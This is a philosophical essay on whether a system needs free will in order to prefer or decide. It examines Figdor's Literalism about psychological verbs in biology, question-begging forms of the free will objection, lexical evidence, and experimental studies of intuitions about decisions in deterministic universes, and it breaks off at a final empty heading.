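# Does a system need free will before it can prefer or decide?

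## What do scientists mean when they say that a neuron prefers or a fruit fly decides?

Biologists and neuroscientists often report their findings with psychological verbs, such as "prefer", "decide" and "believe", which ascribe a mental capacity, state or act to their subject. In *On the proper domain of psychological predicates*, the philosopher Carrie Figdor (2014) compares a familiar use of "prefer", about infants, with a stranger one, about a neuron. The first sentence, which she credits to Bertenthal (1993), begins "Four-month-olds prefer looking at motion displays that resemble human walking" and contrasts these with displays of random motion. The second, credited to Izhikevich (2007), is about a resonator neuron, which "prefers inputs having frequencies that resonate" with its own subthreshold oscillations. These oscillations are small, rhythmic changes in the cell's voltage that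 are too weak to make it fire. The neuron responds best when incoming pulses arrive in step with them, much as a child on a playground swing goes higher when the pushes come at the right moment.

This way of writing is old and widespread. In 1962 Hubel and Wiesel described a single cell in the visual system as "preferring a slit specific in width and orientation". In 1971 O'Keefe and Dostrovsky found eight cells in the rat's hippocampus that seemed to them to have "preferred spatial orientations". Figdor also cites papers in which scientists write that plants and fruit flies decide and that bacteria communicate linguistically. In *1. The Problem*, the opening post of a blog series on her book *Pieces of Mind* (2018), she adds slime moulds with preferences and earthworms that learn. Joulia Smortchkova's review of the book, also titled *Pieces of Mind*, quotes a bolder claim from the plant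 biologist Anthony Trewavas: "The root cap is an example of plant consciousness or awareness".

The sentences above are harder to discount than popular-science talk of selfish genes, because they come from the technical literature, where they appear beside measurements and read like any other result. It is therefore fair to ask what would make them true. If "prefers" means the same in the infant sentence and the neuron sentence, we could learn something about preferring in general, including our own, from recordings of neurons. Otherwise, we learn only about neurons. Many people feel sure that the meaning differs, and a reason they often give is that neurons and flies have no free will. To assess that reason, we first need to establish what the sentences mean and what free will is.

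### Four readings

García Rodríguez (2020), in *Cognition beyond the human domain*, uses three yes-or-no questions to distinguish four readings of psychological verbs. The first is whether the verbs mean anything when their subject is a neuron or a plant, and those who say no hold the Nonsense view. The second is whether scientists use them literally, and those who say no to this hold the Metaphor view. The third is whether the verbs pick out the same property that they pick out in people. Those who say no hold the Technical view, and those who say yes hold Literalism, which is Figdor's position.

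The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker defend the Nonsense view. In *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle* (2006), they argue that a sentence has to make sense before it can be true or false, and that it makes sense to ascribe a belief or a decision only to something that could show it in its behaviour. A small girl who sees the cat run under the sofa and toddles over to look for it shows what she thinks, but no part of her brain can behave in this way. Bennett and Hacker therefore hold that neuroscientists who write that the brain decides are ascribing an attribute of the whole animal to one of its parts. They call this mistake the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the theory of parts and wholes. They compare it to saying that an aeroplane's engines fly, when flying is something the whole aeroplane does, even though its flight is entirely mechanical.

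This charge applies to neurons but not to fruit flies or plants, which are whole organisms. To show that the sentence about the fly is nonsense, one would have to argue instead that nothing a fly does could count as showing a decision. Bennett and Hacker do say something similar about the oyster. In their view, it cannot behave thoughtfully, so it makes no sense to say that it has thoughts. They also regard talk of computers remembering or calculating as a manner of speaking that is mistaken if taken literally but does not confuse part with whole. According to García Rodríguez, Figdor answers that the rules for these verbs have changed, since scientists now apply them partly on the basis of mathematical models. That seems enough to show that the neuron sentences have a use, but not yet that this use is the same as the old one.

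On the Metaphor view, these sentences make sense in the way that "the market is nervous" does. People understand the remark without thinking that the market has feelings. Figdor attributes this reading to John Searle, a philosopher of mind, and García Rodríguez adds Wilfrid Sellars, though a review of Figdor's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews observes that the book attributes the view to no single person. The view is attractive because it lets biologists be informative without treating a cell as a small person. But a metaphor departs from a literal meaning, so this reading works only if the literal meaning of "prefer" already excludes neurons, which is the point in dispute.

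In *4. The Technical View, and Summing Up*, Figdor considers the Technical view the strongest competitor to her own. On this view, "prefers" may have a separate technical sense in science, as "work" does in physics. A physicist who says that a man standing still with a heavy suitcase does no work on it is speaking literally, but doesn't mean what the man would call work. One version of the view holds that "prefers", when applied to non-humans, refers only to a pattern of behaviour. Another holds that it refers to a more limited capacity related to the human one. For this second version, Figdor cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who has written that a part of the brain can "sort of believe" something without fully believing it. *Does the Brain Think? (2022)* instead counts Dennett among those who take such statements about the brain as literal truths.

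An anonymous referee of Figdor's 2014 paper argued for treating people and neurons differently. Reporting an adult's preference licenses many further inferences, the referee wrote, whereas reporting a neuron's is only "a colorful redescription of the observed behavior". The referee has a point. If I learn that a colleague prefers tea, I can guess what she will order and buy, but if I learn that a neuron prefers a certain frequency, I know only how it will fire. However, psychologists infer a four-month-old's preference from where the child looks and for how long, and they could replace "prefer looking at" with "look longer at" without losing any data. So the availability of a plainer description cannot by itself separate neurons from people. Figdor says that anyone may be a behaviourist about preferring, provided they are one about humans too, and she asks defenders of the Technical view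 for a principled place to draw the line. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews replies that she has left out the possibility that the verbs refer to a capacity in the fly that is different from ours without being a lesser version of it, which is how comparative psychologists often think about varieties of memory.

According to Literalists, psychological verbs in these scientific contexts are literal by default and refer to the same capacities as they do in humans. A sentence can be literal and still be false, as "Whales are fish" is. In *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)*, Figdor allows that the new uses may all turn out to be bad science and that humans may be the only creatures with any psychological properties. Her claim is that evidence could show the sentences to be true or false. Smortchkova accordingly separates Figdor's thesis about meaning from her thesis about the world,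 which is that other living things do share these capacities (Anti-Exceptionalism). One can accept the thesis about meaning and still deny that any fly has ever decided anything, for instance on the ground that flies lack free will.

These four readings may not be the only ones. *Does the Brain Think?* defends another for sentences about brains, in which "brain" stands for the human being, as "wheels" can stand for a car, so "the brain decides" means that the person decides. This is plausible for many sentences in textbooks. It is much less plausible for the resonator neuron, because the scientist's evidence concerns one cell's response to its inputs and no person's preference is involved.

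### Preference, choice and decision

The neuron sentence is about preferring and the fly sentence is about deciding, which are different things. A preference is a state of ranking or favouring one thing over another. People can have preferences while asleep, and about things they can't control, as when a farmer prefers rain to hail. Choosing is selecting an option. People usually choose what they prefer, but a guest may take the smaller slice out of politeness, and a shopper facing forty identical tins has to take one without preferring any.

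A decision is an act or process that settles a question, either about what to do or about what is the case. A bank clerk who looks at a signature and decides that it is forged has settled a question without choosing a course of action. Decisions also happen at a time and a place. Bennett and Hacker, who disagree with Searle on most things, agree with him that deciding is a real event, and they give the example of deciding in one's study how to phrase an argument. By contrast, people don't normally ask at what moment someone preferred tea.

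Ordinary English partly blurs the distinction between preference and choice. WordNet, a large electronic dictionary that Figdor consults, lists two frequent senses of "prefer", to like better (a preference as just described) and to opt between alternatives (a choice). The distinction is even harder to draw in the laboratory, because experimenters can observe only selections and responses and must infer the preference from them. It still matters for the question about free will, because somebody might think it absurd to require free will for favouring warmth over cold, but quite reasonable to require it for making up one's mind.

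### What it would mean to require free will

If nothing can prefer or decide without free will, then free will is a necessary condition for preferring and deciding. Oxygen is likewise necessary for a candle to burn in an ordinary room, though it is not sufficient, because the candle also needs a wick and a spark. Claims of necessity are easy to refute, since one clear case of a decision by something without free will would refute the claim about deciding. They are hard to establish, because even a long list of cases in which free will accompanies preferring or deciding proves little. Everyone who ever preferred tea to coffee had a liver, but this does not show that preferring requires one.

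Some necessary conditions are part of a word's meaning, as a widow must have had a spouse. Others have to be discovered, as chemists discovered that water must contain hydrogen. Figdor grants that such a discovery could still show that neurons do not prefer, because they lack some other capacity that preferring requires. The claim that a system needs free will before it can prefer or decide might be of either kind, and the two kinds would need different evidence. The claim is about whether the system has free will, so a person who has it could still make a particular decision unfreely, under threat or in a panic.

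"Free will" itself is the larger difficulty, since people use the phrase for at least three things:

- The power to do otherwise with the same past and laws. The agent could have acted differently even if everything up to that moment, and every law of nature, had been exactly as it was.
- Control by one's own reasons. The agent acts because of what she wants and believes, and would have acted differently if she had wanted or believed something else.
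- The control that someone must have in order to deserve blame. This is more than being a suitable person to correct or restrain.

"Free will" can mean control by one's own reasons, the control that blame requires, or the ability to do otherwise given the same past and the same laws of nature. A three-year-old who takes the last biscuit from her brother's plate shows how these differ. She takes it because she is hungry and he is looking out of the window. She would have asked for half if he had been watching, and left it alone if it had contained raisins, so her own reasons control what she does. But she lacks the control that blame requires, because she hardly understands what is wrong with taking a biscuit. Her father tells her off so that she will learn to ask, not because he thinks she deserves to suffer. Her behaviour doesn't show whether she could have left the biscuit given the same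 past and laws. If the state of her brain and surroundings allowed only one outcome, she still took it for her own reasons. If several outcomes were open and it was up to her which one happened, she still does not deserve blame. Anyone who says that a fly cannot decide because it has no free will therefore needs to specify which of the three the fly lacks.

Most of the philosophical debate is about how these kinds of control relate to determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix every later event. It follows from this definition that if determinism is true, nobody can do otherwise given the same past and laws. Compatibilists hold that free will can exist even so, and they commonly explain it as some form of control by reasons, which determinism does not threaten. Incompatibilists hold that free will cannot exist if determinism is true. Those who believe that some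 agents have free will are called libertarians (the name is unrelated to the political doctrine), and they must hold that determinism is false. Free will sceptics hold that humans lack the kind of free will needed to deserve blame or praise. Some of them think so because they accept determinism, while others argue that chance events in the brain would give us no more control than determined ones. Their claim is about desert, so they can still agree that the child took the biscuit because she was hungry.

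## How does the free will objection work, and where can it beg the question?

When Figdor says that neurons literally prefer some inputs to others, people often answer that neurons have no free will. Figdor mentions this answer at the end of the second section of her 2014 paper, where she calls free will "a frequently mentioned contender" among the capacities that preferring might require. She does not lay it out as an argument, but it seems to go like this:

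1. Anything that prefers has free will.
2. Neurons do not have free will.
3. Therefore, neurons do not prefer.

Premise 1 is the free will condition applied to preferring. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject at least one premise. The same argument can be made about flies and deciding.

This conclusion would make the neuroscientist's sentence false rather than metaphorical. Yet the reaction Figdor usually gets is "They don't mean it literally". To reach that claim, objectors must also argue that good scientists would not write something so obviously false, so they must mean something else. We do reason this way about "The earth pirouetted around the sun", because every English speaker knows that pirouetting is for dancers. The argument is less convincing for "prefer", because it is hard to believe that Hubel and Wiesel, or their readers, thought the sentence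 about the cell and the slit was obviously false.

### What counts as begging the question

An argument begs the question when it rests on a premise that anyone who doubts the conclusion would have no reason to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives an example that closely resembles the dispute about neurons. Everyone agrees that murder is wrong, but people disagree about whether capital punishment is murder. If someone argues that capital punishment is wrong because it is murder, the conclusion follows, but an opponent who regards executions as justified killing has been given no reason to accept the premise. The entry therefore treats begging the question as an epistemic fault, a failure to give someone grounds for belief, rather than a logical one.

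The free will objection does not beg the question merely because its conclusion follows from its premises. Suppose someone wonders whether Tom is a bachelor, and a friend points out that bachelors are unmarried and that Tom has a wife. This is a good argument because the doubter can confirm both premises without first deciding whether Tom is a bachelor. She knows the first because she speaks English, and she can check the second in the marriage register.

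Whether an argument begs the question can also depend on how the person using it came to believe the premise. Ritola (2009), in *Two Accounts of Begging the Question*, considers the argument that Jones is a man who has never married and is therefore a bachelor. It is a good argument from someone who has looked Jones up in the municipal records. But another person might have assumed from Jones's appearance that he was a bachelor, inferred that he had never married, and then forgotten where that belief came from. If that person now offers the belief as evidence that Jones is a bachelor, the argument is circular. People who deny that neurons have free will could be making the same mistake if they deny it only because they already felt sure that neurons have no preferences or other mental states.

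Philosophers have not agreed on exactly what makes an argument beg the question. Elgin (2020), in *On question-begging and analytic content*, proposes that an argument does so just when its conclusion is an analytic part of its premises, which means roughly that the conclusion is already contained in their meaning. On this account, even "Jones is a bachelor, so he is unmarried" would seem to beg the question. But the argument about Tom's wife gives the doubter new grounds for belief, and an objector needs to do the same for someone who is undecided about neurons.

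### Figdor's two charges

Figdor calls preferring the "initial capacity" and free will, or anything else preferring is supposed to require, a "further" capacity. She concedes that neurons might turn out to lack something preferring requires. If populations of neurons had preferences and single neurons did not, she would count that as an ordinary correction to the science. But she rejects ruling neurons out in advance based on intuitions about what preferring requires or about which things could have it. In her view, people who do this risk begging the question in two ways.

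Objectors may beg the question in premise 2 by assuming that non-humans lack free will, when this is something for scientists to discover. If asked how they know that neurons lack free will, objectors can point to facts about cells, or they can reply that a cell obviously couldn't have it. The second reply relies on the conviction that only humans have real psychological capacities, which Figdor disputes. But the charge has limited force in the case of free will. Many people who think that neurons prefer would happily agree that neurons have no free will, because they don't think preferring requires it. Using a premise that these people already accept does not beg the question against them, even if the objectors' own reasons for it are poor.

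Figdor's other charge concerns premise 1 and is more serious. Objectors may assume that only things with the further capacity truly have the initial one, even though the nature of the initial capacity is part of the dispute. Suppose an objector defends the free will condition with examples. Her sister prefers tea, her neighbour prefers trains to planes, and both have free will. If she leaves out neurons and flies because she thinks they obviously don't prefer anything, she has used her conclusion to select the evidence for her premise. If she leaves them out because their status is in dispute, that is fair, but then her examples show only that humans who prefer things have free will, which a Literalist can accept.

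Even if free will makes a real difference to how humans prefer, other systems might still prefer without it. Figdor suggests that we could then coin a new verb for preferring in the human way. English already has many verbs for doing something in a particular manner, which linguists call troponyms. For example, to pirouette is to rotate as a dancer does. A planet rotates without pirouetting, and a neuron might likewise prefer without preferring in the human way. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports that Figdor's later book rejects separate words for human and neuronal preferring, because they would hide a deep continuity. But the suggestion still exposes a gap in the objection, because evidence that free will affects human preferring doesn't establish whether all preferring requires free will or only the human manner of preferring does.

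Figdor also suggests that human and neuronal preferring may share something deeper, perhaps something a mathematical model would capture. Learning this would improve our understanding of preferring, as the discovery of atomic structure improved our understanding of gold. Scientists might also find an important difference alongside a deep similarity and decide that the similarity matters more, just as chemists call all isotopes of oxygen "oxygen" despite their differences.

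### What would support the free will condition?

An objector can answer the charge about premise 1 by giving a reason for it that someone undecided about neurons could accept. If the free will condition is part of the meaning of "prefer", then "it prefers warmth but has no free will" should strike English speakers as contradictory, much as "he is a bachelor and his wife is a dentist" does. That comparison is demanding, since critics such as the philosopher Jerry Fodor deny that even "bachelor" has a true definition, according to *Note on analyticity and the definability of "bachelor"*. If the condition is instead more like the discovery that water contains hydrogen, the objector needs a theory of preferring that starts from cases both sides accept and explains why preferring cannot occur without free will. It is not enough that the familiar cases are human because, as Figdor points out, we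 may learn about minds from the human case without humans being the standard for everything else. She asks her critics which features of human capacities are essential to those capacities, and what our best evidence for this is.

Some critics do offer evidence. Drayson (2020), in *Why I am not a Literalist*, argues that there are scientific reasons to doubt that fruit flies decide. Psychologists model deciding as a series of steps, including identifying a goal, retrieving options from memory and selecting a rule for comparing them. Neuroscientists have models of how brains might carry out these steps. Drayson says that nobody has successfully applied these models to flies, which lack the relevant neural structures or reasoning skills. A Literalist may doubt that all these steps are essential to deciding, and Figdor does complain that such models take an absurdly complicated human as the standard.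 But that dispute is about evidence that both sides can examine. Drayson's argument also doesn't mention free will, so someone can deny that flies decide without relying on it.

Preferring may also have no necessary conditions. In *Reply to Figdor*, García Rodríguez (2020) argues that Figdor's own case for Literalism begs the question. He also defends what he calls the No-Core view, on which something belongs to a psychological category if it has some features from an open-ended pool, though not all of them and not always the same ones. He compares this with fruit, which is typically sweet and eaten for dessert. Blackcurrants are sharp and nobody serves cucumber for dessert, but both are fruits. Free will might likewise be a feature of typical cases of preferring that other cases can lack. If so, premise 1 is false even if every human who prefers has free will. García Rodríguez reports that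 Figdor has endorsed the No-Core view. That fits rather awkwardly with her earlier concession that preferring might require some further capacity, since on that view it is hard to see how any one capacity could be required in every case.

### Three senses of free will and one neuron

The objection changes with the meaning of "free will". Suppose first that it means the control someone must have to deserve blame. Premise 2 is then safe, since nobody thinks that a resonator neuron deserves blame for firing. The objection therefore depends on premise 1, which now implies that nothing can prefer unless it is capable of deserving blame. But four-month-olds prefer some displays to others, and they can't deserve blame for anything. An objector could reply that infants will grow into people who can, but this would replace the claim that one must have free will in order to prefer with the claim that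 one must be going to have it. Free will sceptics who accepted premise 1 would have to conclude that no human has ever preferred anything.

Now suppose free will means the power to do otherwise given the same past and laws. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science says incompatibilists typically require this in addition to responsiveness to reasons. If determinism is true, neither neurons nor humans have this power, and premise 1 then implies that nobody has ever preferred tea to coffee. An objector who finds this unacceptable has to give up premise 1 or rely on determinism being false.

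If determinism is false, premise 2 needs more support than it usually gets. Big Questions Online's *What Are the Implications of the Free Will Debate* describes an ambitious conception of free will, on which the laws governing a person's brain sometimes fix only the probabilities of deciding one way or another. Chance may also affect whether a neuron close to its firing threshold fires. If so, a neuron that fired could have stayed silent given the same past and laws. Objectors can reasonably answer that the neuron doesn't control whether it fires, but then their case against the neuron rests on its lack of control, and they need to say what sort of control they mean.

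The most natural answer is control by one's own reasons. Premise 1 is most plausible in this sense, at least for deciding, since whatever makes up its mind seems to do so in light of what it wants and believes. Premise 2 looks plausible too, but objectors are most likely to argue in a circle here, because a system's reasons include its preferences. If they say that the neuron has no reasons of its own because it doesn't prefer anything, they are using the conclusion to support premise 2.

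Big Questions Online describes a modest conception of free will as the ability to make rational, informed decisions without undue force and to act on some of them. On this conception, whether a fly has free will depends partly on whether it can make decisions. Saying that a fly can't decide because it has no free will therefore begs the question, unless we have other grounds for denying that it has free will.

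To avoid circular reasoning, an objector needs separate evidence that neurons lack reasons. For example, it may well be that nothing inside a neuron represents the results of firing and of staying silent, and neuroscientists could investigate this without first deciding whether neurons have preferences. But a system that can't represent two outcomes arguably can't prefer one to the other. If so, the objector could argue directly from the lack of representation and leave out free will.

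I suspect the objection often sounds stronger than it is because people switch between these senses. The claim that neurons lack free will is most obvious when "free will" means the control that blame requires, but the claim that deciding requires free will is most plausible when the phrase means control by reasons. Anyone who combines the two premises while switching meanings commits the fallacy of equivocation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this fallacy with an argument that death is happiness, which works only if "the end of life" means dying in one premise and the purpose of living in the other. Equivocating is a different mistake from begging the question, and objectors can avoid it by specifying which sense they mean.

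### Do language, consciousness or inferential role make better conditions?

Critics can replace free will in premise 1 with another capacity, such as language, and keep the rest of the argument. Figdor cites the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued in 1975 that only creatures with language have beliefs. Davidson reasoned that a believer must understand that beliefs can be mistaken, and that only creatures who interpret one another's speech come to understand this. One may object that this seems too much to require of a dog that believes there is a cat up the tree, but someone undecided about whether animals have beliefs could find the argument persuasive. It therefore supports the language condition better than a bare appeal to intuition supports the free will condition.

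However, Davidson's argument concerns belief, and it would need much more work to apply to preferring, since four-month-olds have preferences but don't speak. Figdor replies that language may be necessary for what a person believes without being necessary for believing. Nobody could believe that the rent is due on Tuesday without a good deal of language and social life, but it doesn't follow that every belief requires them. The claim that non-humans lack language is also open to challenge. Figdor quotes biologists who write that bacteria communicate linguistically, though it's fair to ask whether they mean the kind of language that Davidson's argument requires.

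The consciousness condition has a clear advantage over the language condition because the parties largely agree that neurons aren't conscious. Schwitzgebel (2015), in *Do Neurons Literally Have Preferences?*, stresses that Figdor does not think neurons tingle with delight when they receive the stimuli they prefer. The argument then depends on whether preferring requires consciousness. One could make this true by calling only conscious states "mental", but Figdor notes that the disagreement would then be merely verbal. Baumeister, Lau and colleagues (2018), in *On the Necessity of Consciousness for Sophisticated Human Action*, argue from experiments that conscious thought is necessary for many human behaviours. No one in this argument has offered as much evidence for the free will condition, but evidence about many behaviours in one species doesn't show that every preference requires consciousness.

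The condition with the best support is probably inferential role. Figdor's referee found that an adult's preference supports a wealth of further inferences that a neuron's does not. A commenter on Schwitzgebel's post gives the example of a dog, Toby, who prefers hamburger but eats his dog food and leaves the meat on the counter because he believes that stealing it will get him corrected. Toby's preference helps to explain his behaviour only in combination with his other beliefs and desires, and the commenter can't see how a similar description could be true of a neuron.

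Figdor objects that the referee's description of the neuron sentences begs the question, and it does if the referee simply asserts that those sentences report only behaviour. The commenter's version is harder to dismiss. It includes a dog, so it doesn't assume that only humans have preferences, and it offers an account of what preferring is rather than adding a separate capacity to it. It also gives us something to look for, which is whether a system's tendency to favour one thing changes in sensible ways when its other states change. In a comment under the post, Figdor warns that we exaggerate the gap between complex humans and simple, hardwired creatures, and adds that not all of our own real decisions are weighty. Schwitzgebel compares preferring with crawling. Worms arguably crawl without legs, so perhaps preferring also has a less demanding form that Toby and a neuron share.

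These replies show that the inferential role condition needs a threshold, but nobody in this exchange says how rich a creature's mental life must be to meet it. A threshold low enough to admit four-month-olds may also admit some insects. A fly whose choice between two smells depended on its hunger and on what happened the last time it followed each smell would come closer to Toby than a resonator neuron does. An experimenter could test whether the fly's choices depended on these things without knowing whether it had free will.

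## Is free will part of what the words “prefer” and “decide” mean?

The free will condition might be true because of what "prefer" and "decide" mean. If so, competent English speakers already follow it, even if they have never thought about free will, and their use of the words should show signs of it. Linguists have studied how such verbs relate to other verbs. Experimental philosophers, who test philosophical claims with surveys, have also asked hundreds of people whether anyone makes decisions in an imaginary deterministic universe and whether imaginary robots have free will.

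### Where the verbs stand in the dictionary

"Covet" is a troponym of "want" because it names a particular way of wanting, just as "pirouette" names a particular way of rotating. Verbs connected in this way form ladders. "Pirouette" is near the bottom of one, with "rotate", "turn" and "move" above it. According to Figdor, the verb ladders in WordNet rarely have more than four rungs, whereas nouns can have fifteen levels or more. Verbs lower on a ladder tend to restrict their subjects more. For example, only a dancer can literally pirouette, although almost anything can move.

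Figdor uses this pattern to test the belief that only humans can literally prefer. If that were right, "prefer" should resemble "pirouette" in being low in its WordNet hierarchy, fairly uncommon, and metaphorical when the subject is a neuron. WordNet lists two common senses of "prefer", which fall under "like" and "choose". It also lists two rare senses that involve human dealings, favouring one party over another and paying one creditor before the rest. Figdor traced the common senses up to verbs such as "want" and "identify", and found routes with no explicit restriction to humans.

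Linguists also group verbs by the grammatical patterns they allow, as Levin did for over 3,000 English verbs in 1993. Figdor argues that if psychological verbs applied only to humans, they should form their own groups, as ballet verbs do. But "see" shares a group with "detect", and the group for psychological states includes "startle" and "stimulate", which often go with non-human nouns. She allows that some verbs in these groups, perhaps "covet", may apply only to people, but it doesn't follow that "want" does too.

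This is good evidence that "prefer" isn't restricted to humans, but less direct evidence about whether it requires free will. A verb could apply to any species and still require free will, since someone might think that dolphins have it. Dictionaries also leave out much that speakers take for granted. The definition "like better" doesn't mention having a mind, yet most people would say that liking requires one. So an objector can't cite the dictionary for the free will condition, but might still find other support for it.

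There is also less evidence for "decide", because Figdor traces only "prefer" through the hierarchy in detail. She reports that linguists put the two verbs in different classes. The subject of "prefer" is an experiencer, like the tourist who admires a painting, while the subject of "decide" is an agent. "Agent" here is only a grammatical label for whoever or whatever performs the action. But the label fits the common feeling that deciding is something we do, and people talk more readily about freedom in what they do than in what they like.

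### Puns and contradictions

An objector may reply that "prefer" has become ambiguous, as "cookie" has. The cookie in a child's backpack and the cookie on a computer's hard drive are different sorts of thing. We can show this by using the word once for both, as in "The child and the computer each had a cookie in storage", which sounds like a pun. Linguists call this the zeugma test, and Figdor borrows another example from Croft and Cruse: "John and his driver's license expired last Thursday".

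We can do the same with her sentences about infants and neurons. "Infants prefer displays that resemble walking, and resonator neurons inputs that match their own rhythm" is clumsy, but it doesn't sound like a pun. Figdor concludes that the objector needs another reason to think the verb's reference has changed. She adds that writers usually mark such a large change, at least at first, for example with scare quotes, but biologists typically don't.

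The zeugma test is better at detecting gross ambiguity than subtle differences in meaning. "The shareholders were nervous, and so was the market" isn't a pun either, though half of it is a metaphor. We also can't use the test to find out whether free will is part of the meaning of "prefer". If "prefer" had a single meaning that included free will, half of the sentence about infants and neurons would be false, but the sentence still wouldn't be a pun.

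Figdor gives another reason to expect verbs to keep their reference when scientists apply them to new things. In a 2008 study by Tranel and colleagues, healthy participants watched film clips of activities such as cutting, pushing and bending, and named them correctly about 91 per cent of the time. Figdor takes this to suggest that people classify many activities without much regard to the objects involved. That is plausible for pushing, which looks much the same whether a child or a bulldozer does it. But a decision isn't visible on film in the same way, so it is less clear that the result applies to "decide".

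A more direct test is to deny that a decision was free and see whether the result is a contradiction. "She decided, but not freely" doesn't seem to contradict itself the way "She is a widow, but she has never married" does. A shopkeeper who opens the till for a man with a knife decides to open it, and we can consistently add that he didn't do so freely. "He freely decided" also doesn't sound redundant the way "unmarried bachelor" does.

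However, the shopkeeper may still have free will, so a better test is "She decided, but she has never had free will". Whether this sounds contradictory depends on what "free will" means. If free will means the control that blame requires, there is no contradiction, since parents often say that a toddler has decided to hide under the table. If it means the power to do otherwise given the same past and laws of nature, a biographer could write "He decided to emigrate, and given everything that had happened to him he was bound to" without puzzling many readers. But if it means control by one's own reasons, the test gives the condition most support, because "She decided to emigrate, and nothing she wanted or believed had any bearing on it" comes close to a contradiction.

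Companies seem to be another counterexample. Newspapers report that a company has decided to close a factory, and readers don't suppose that the company has free will beyond that of its staff. But someone could object that this is shorthand for a decision by the directors, who do have free will.

People can also miss contradictions. "The village barber is a man who shaves all the men in the village who don't shave themselves, and no others" sounds like an ordinary description. But if he lives in the village, it is contradictory, because he would have to shave himself if and only if he didn't. Other sentences sound absurd without being contradictory, such as "It is raining, but I don't believe it". So if "She decided, but she has never had free will" sounds acceptable or odd, that is some evidence about what "decide" means, but not proof.

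### Did "prefer" already have a thinner sense?

Machery (2020), in *What do plants and bacteria want?*, rejects Figdor's claim that these verbs refer to the same capacities in humans and non-humans. He argues that most of the scientists' uses merely extend senses the verbs already had, and that these may be behaviourist senses, which concern only how something behaves. A plausible example is the everyday remark that azaleas prefer acid soil. People who say this mean roughly that azaleas grow better in it, without attributing a mind to them. If "prefer" has long had a sense like this, a neuroscientist could apply it to a neuron without implying that the neuron has anything important in common with a person who prefers tea.

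On Machery's account, unlike the Technical view, the thin sense doesn't have to be new or special to science. This fits well with Drayson's argument that even if Figdor's scientific claims were correct, they wouldn't show that psychological predicates are undergoing radical conceptual change. If the biologists are extending an old sense, there may be little change to explain. The zeugma test also slightly supports Machery's account. "My aunt prefers sherry, and her azaleas acid soil" sounds slightly like a joke, though perhaps only because it compares a person with a plant.

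After Machery's commentary, Figdor still held that Literalism was the best interpretation of these uses. She demands that the Technical view draw a principled line between human and non-human uses, and the same demand applies to Machery's account. It seems most effective against someone who invents a second sense to avoid applying the ordinary one to flies. Machery could answer that the thin sense was already in use before the biologists needed it, which a historian of English could check. Figdor could then ask why the gardener's "prefer" and the tea drinker's should count as two senses rather than one sense applied to two very different subjects.

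Machery's account is a problem for the free will objection. If "prefer" has a thin sense in the sentence about neurons, that sentence can be true whether or not neurons have free will. The objector can still claim that free will is part of the richer sense we use of people, but the evidence for this would have to come from what speakers say about people.

### Do people decide in a deterministic universe?

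In the studies reported in *Is Incompatibilism Intuitive?* (Nahmias, Morris and colleagues, 2006), most participants judged that people in deterministic scenarios could have free will. This challenges incompatibilists' frequent claim that common sense is on their side. One scenario described a universe that repeatedly restarts from the same initial conditions, with the same laws, so that everyone makes the same decisions every time. Nichols and Knobe (2007) got a different result when they described Universe A, where earlier events completely cause everything that happens, so that when John decides to have French fries at lunch, it had to happen that he would. Participants tended to say that people in this universe couldn't be morally responsible for what they did.

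In *Explaining Away Incompatibilist Intuitions*, Murray and Nahmias (2012) attribute answers of this kind to the mistaken belief that determinism implies bypassing. Bypassing would occur if people ended up doing what they do regardless of what they thought, wanted or tried to do. Determinism doesn't imply this, because John's fondness for French fries may be one of the causes that make his order inevitable. But someone who thinks it does has a good reason to deny that John has free will.

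Murray and Nahmias gave some participants the description of Universe A and others the description of the universe that keeps starting over. Participants then rated, on a six-point scale, whether people there could have free will, be fully responsible and deserve blame. They also rated whether bypassing occurred there, meaning that people's decisions, wants and beliefs had no effect on what they ended up doing. The two groups differed on free will and responsibility, and their answers about bypassing could statistically account for the difference. Murray and Nahmias concluded that the difference was largely caused by participants mistakenly thinking that bypassing occurred.

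Rose and Nichols, in *The Lesson of Bypassing*, point out that this kind of analysis assumes which way the causation runs. We can predict rain from wet roads, but wet roads don't cause rain. Participants might agree that decisions have no effect because they have already denied free will. Rose and Nichols put the same questions to 60 paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, asking about either Universe A or a universe in which human decisions are not determined. A model in which denying free will leads to the bypassing answers fitted the results well, but a model with the order reversed did not fit.

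The bypassing mistake would also have to be oddly selective. People don't seem to think that determinism stops physical causes from affecting volcanoes, and Knobe found that they don't think it stops a computer's programs and data from affecting what the computer does. Rose and Nichols suggest that decisions are different because many people think there would be no decisions in a deterministic universe. These people might agree that decisions have no effect in such a universe because they think it contains none, just as we can agree that random processes have no effect there because there are none.

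To test this suggestion, they gave each of 95 people one of three stories set in a deterministic universe. In the first, John decides to have French fries. In the second, he adds 39 and 6 in his head and concludes that the answer is 45. In the third, an earthquake makes a tree fall over. Of those who read about the French fries, 47 per cent then denied that people make decisions in that universe. Only 12 per cent of the arithmetic group denied that people add numbers there, and everyone in the earthquake group agreed that trees fall over there. People who denied that there were decisions also tended to agree more strongly that what people think and want has no effect on what they do.

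This is the strongest evidence that ordinary speakers connect deciding with indeterminism. Nearly half the group denied that there were any decisions in the story's universe, even though the story mentions the moment at which John "made his decision". Rose and Nichols also cite an unpublished study by Jim Sias, whose participants tended to deny that it made sense to say that a determined agent could make decisions.

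A referee noticed that the arithmetic story described John's reasoning in more detail than the French fries story did, so Rose and Nichols ran another study with more closely matched stories. John looks at a menu and says "French fries". Mark sees that French fries cost $4 and a soda costs $2, and tells a friend that the two together cost $6. The 103 participants rated, on a six-point scale, whether John had made a decision before he spoke and whether Mark had added the prices. The average was 4.07 for John's decision and 4.69 for Mark's addition. Participants were again readier to agree that someone had added than that someone had decided, but both averages were above the midpoint of 3.5, so on average they leaned towards agreeing that John had decided.

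If being undetermined were part of the meaning of "decide", as being unmarried is of "bachelor", we would expect nearly everyone to deny that John decides. But 53 per cent of the French fries group said that people in his universe make decisions. Rose and Nichols claim only that many people think of decisions as undetermined. They leave open how easily ordinary people could accept a notion of deciding that doesn't require indeterminism. Philosophers already have such notions, for example that deciding is calculating which option best satisfies one's preferences.

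Rose and Nichols also didn't ask the French fries group about free will, so we can't tell whether those who denied decisions did so because they thought free will was missing. They may instead think that deciding and free will both require an undetermined future. In that case, a fly with a suitably indeterministic brain could meet this requirement for deciding even if these people were sure it had no free will.

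### Did the participants understand determinism?

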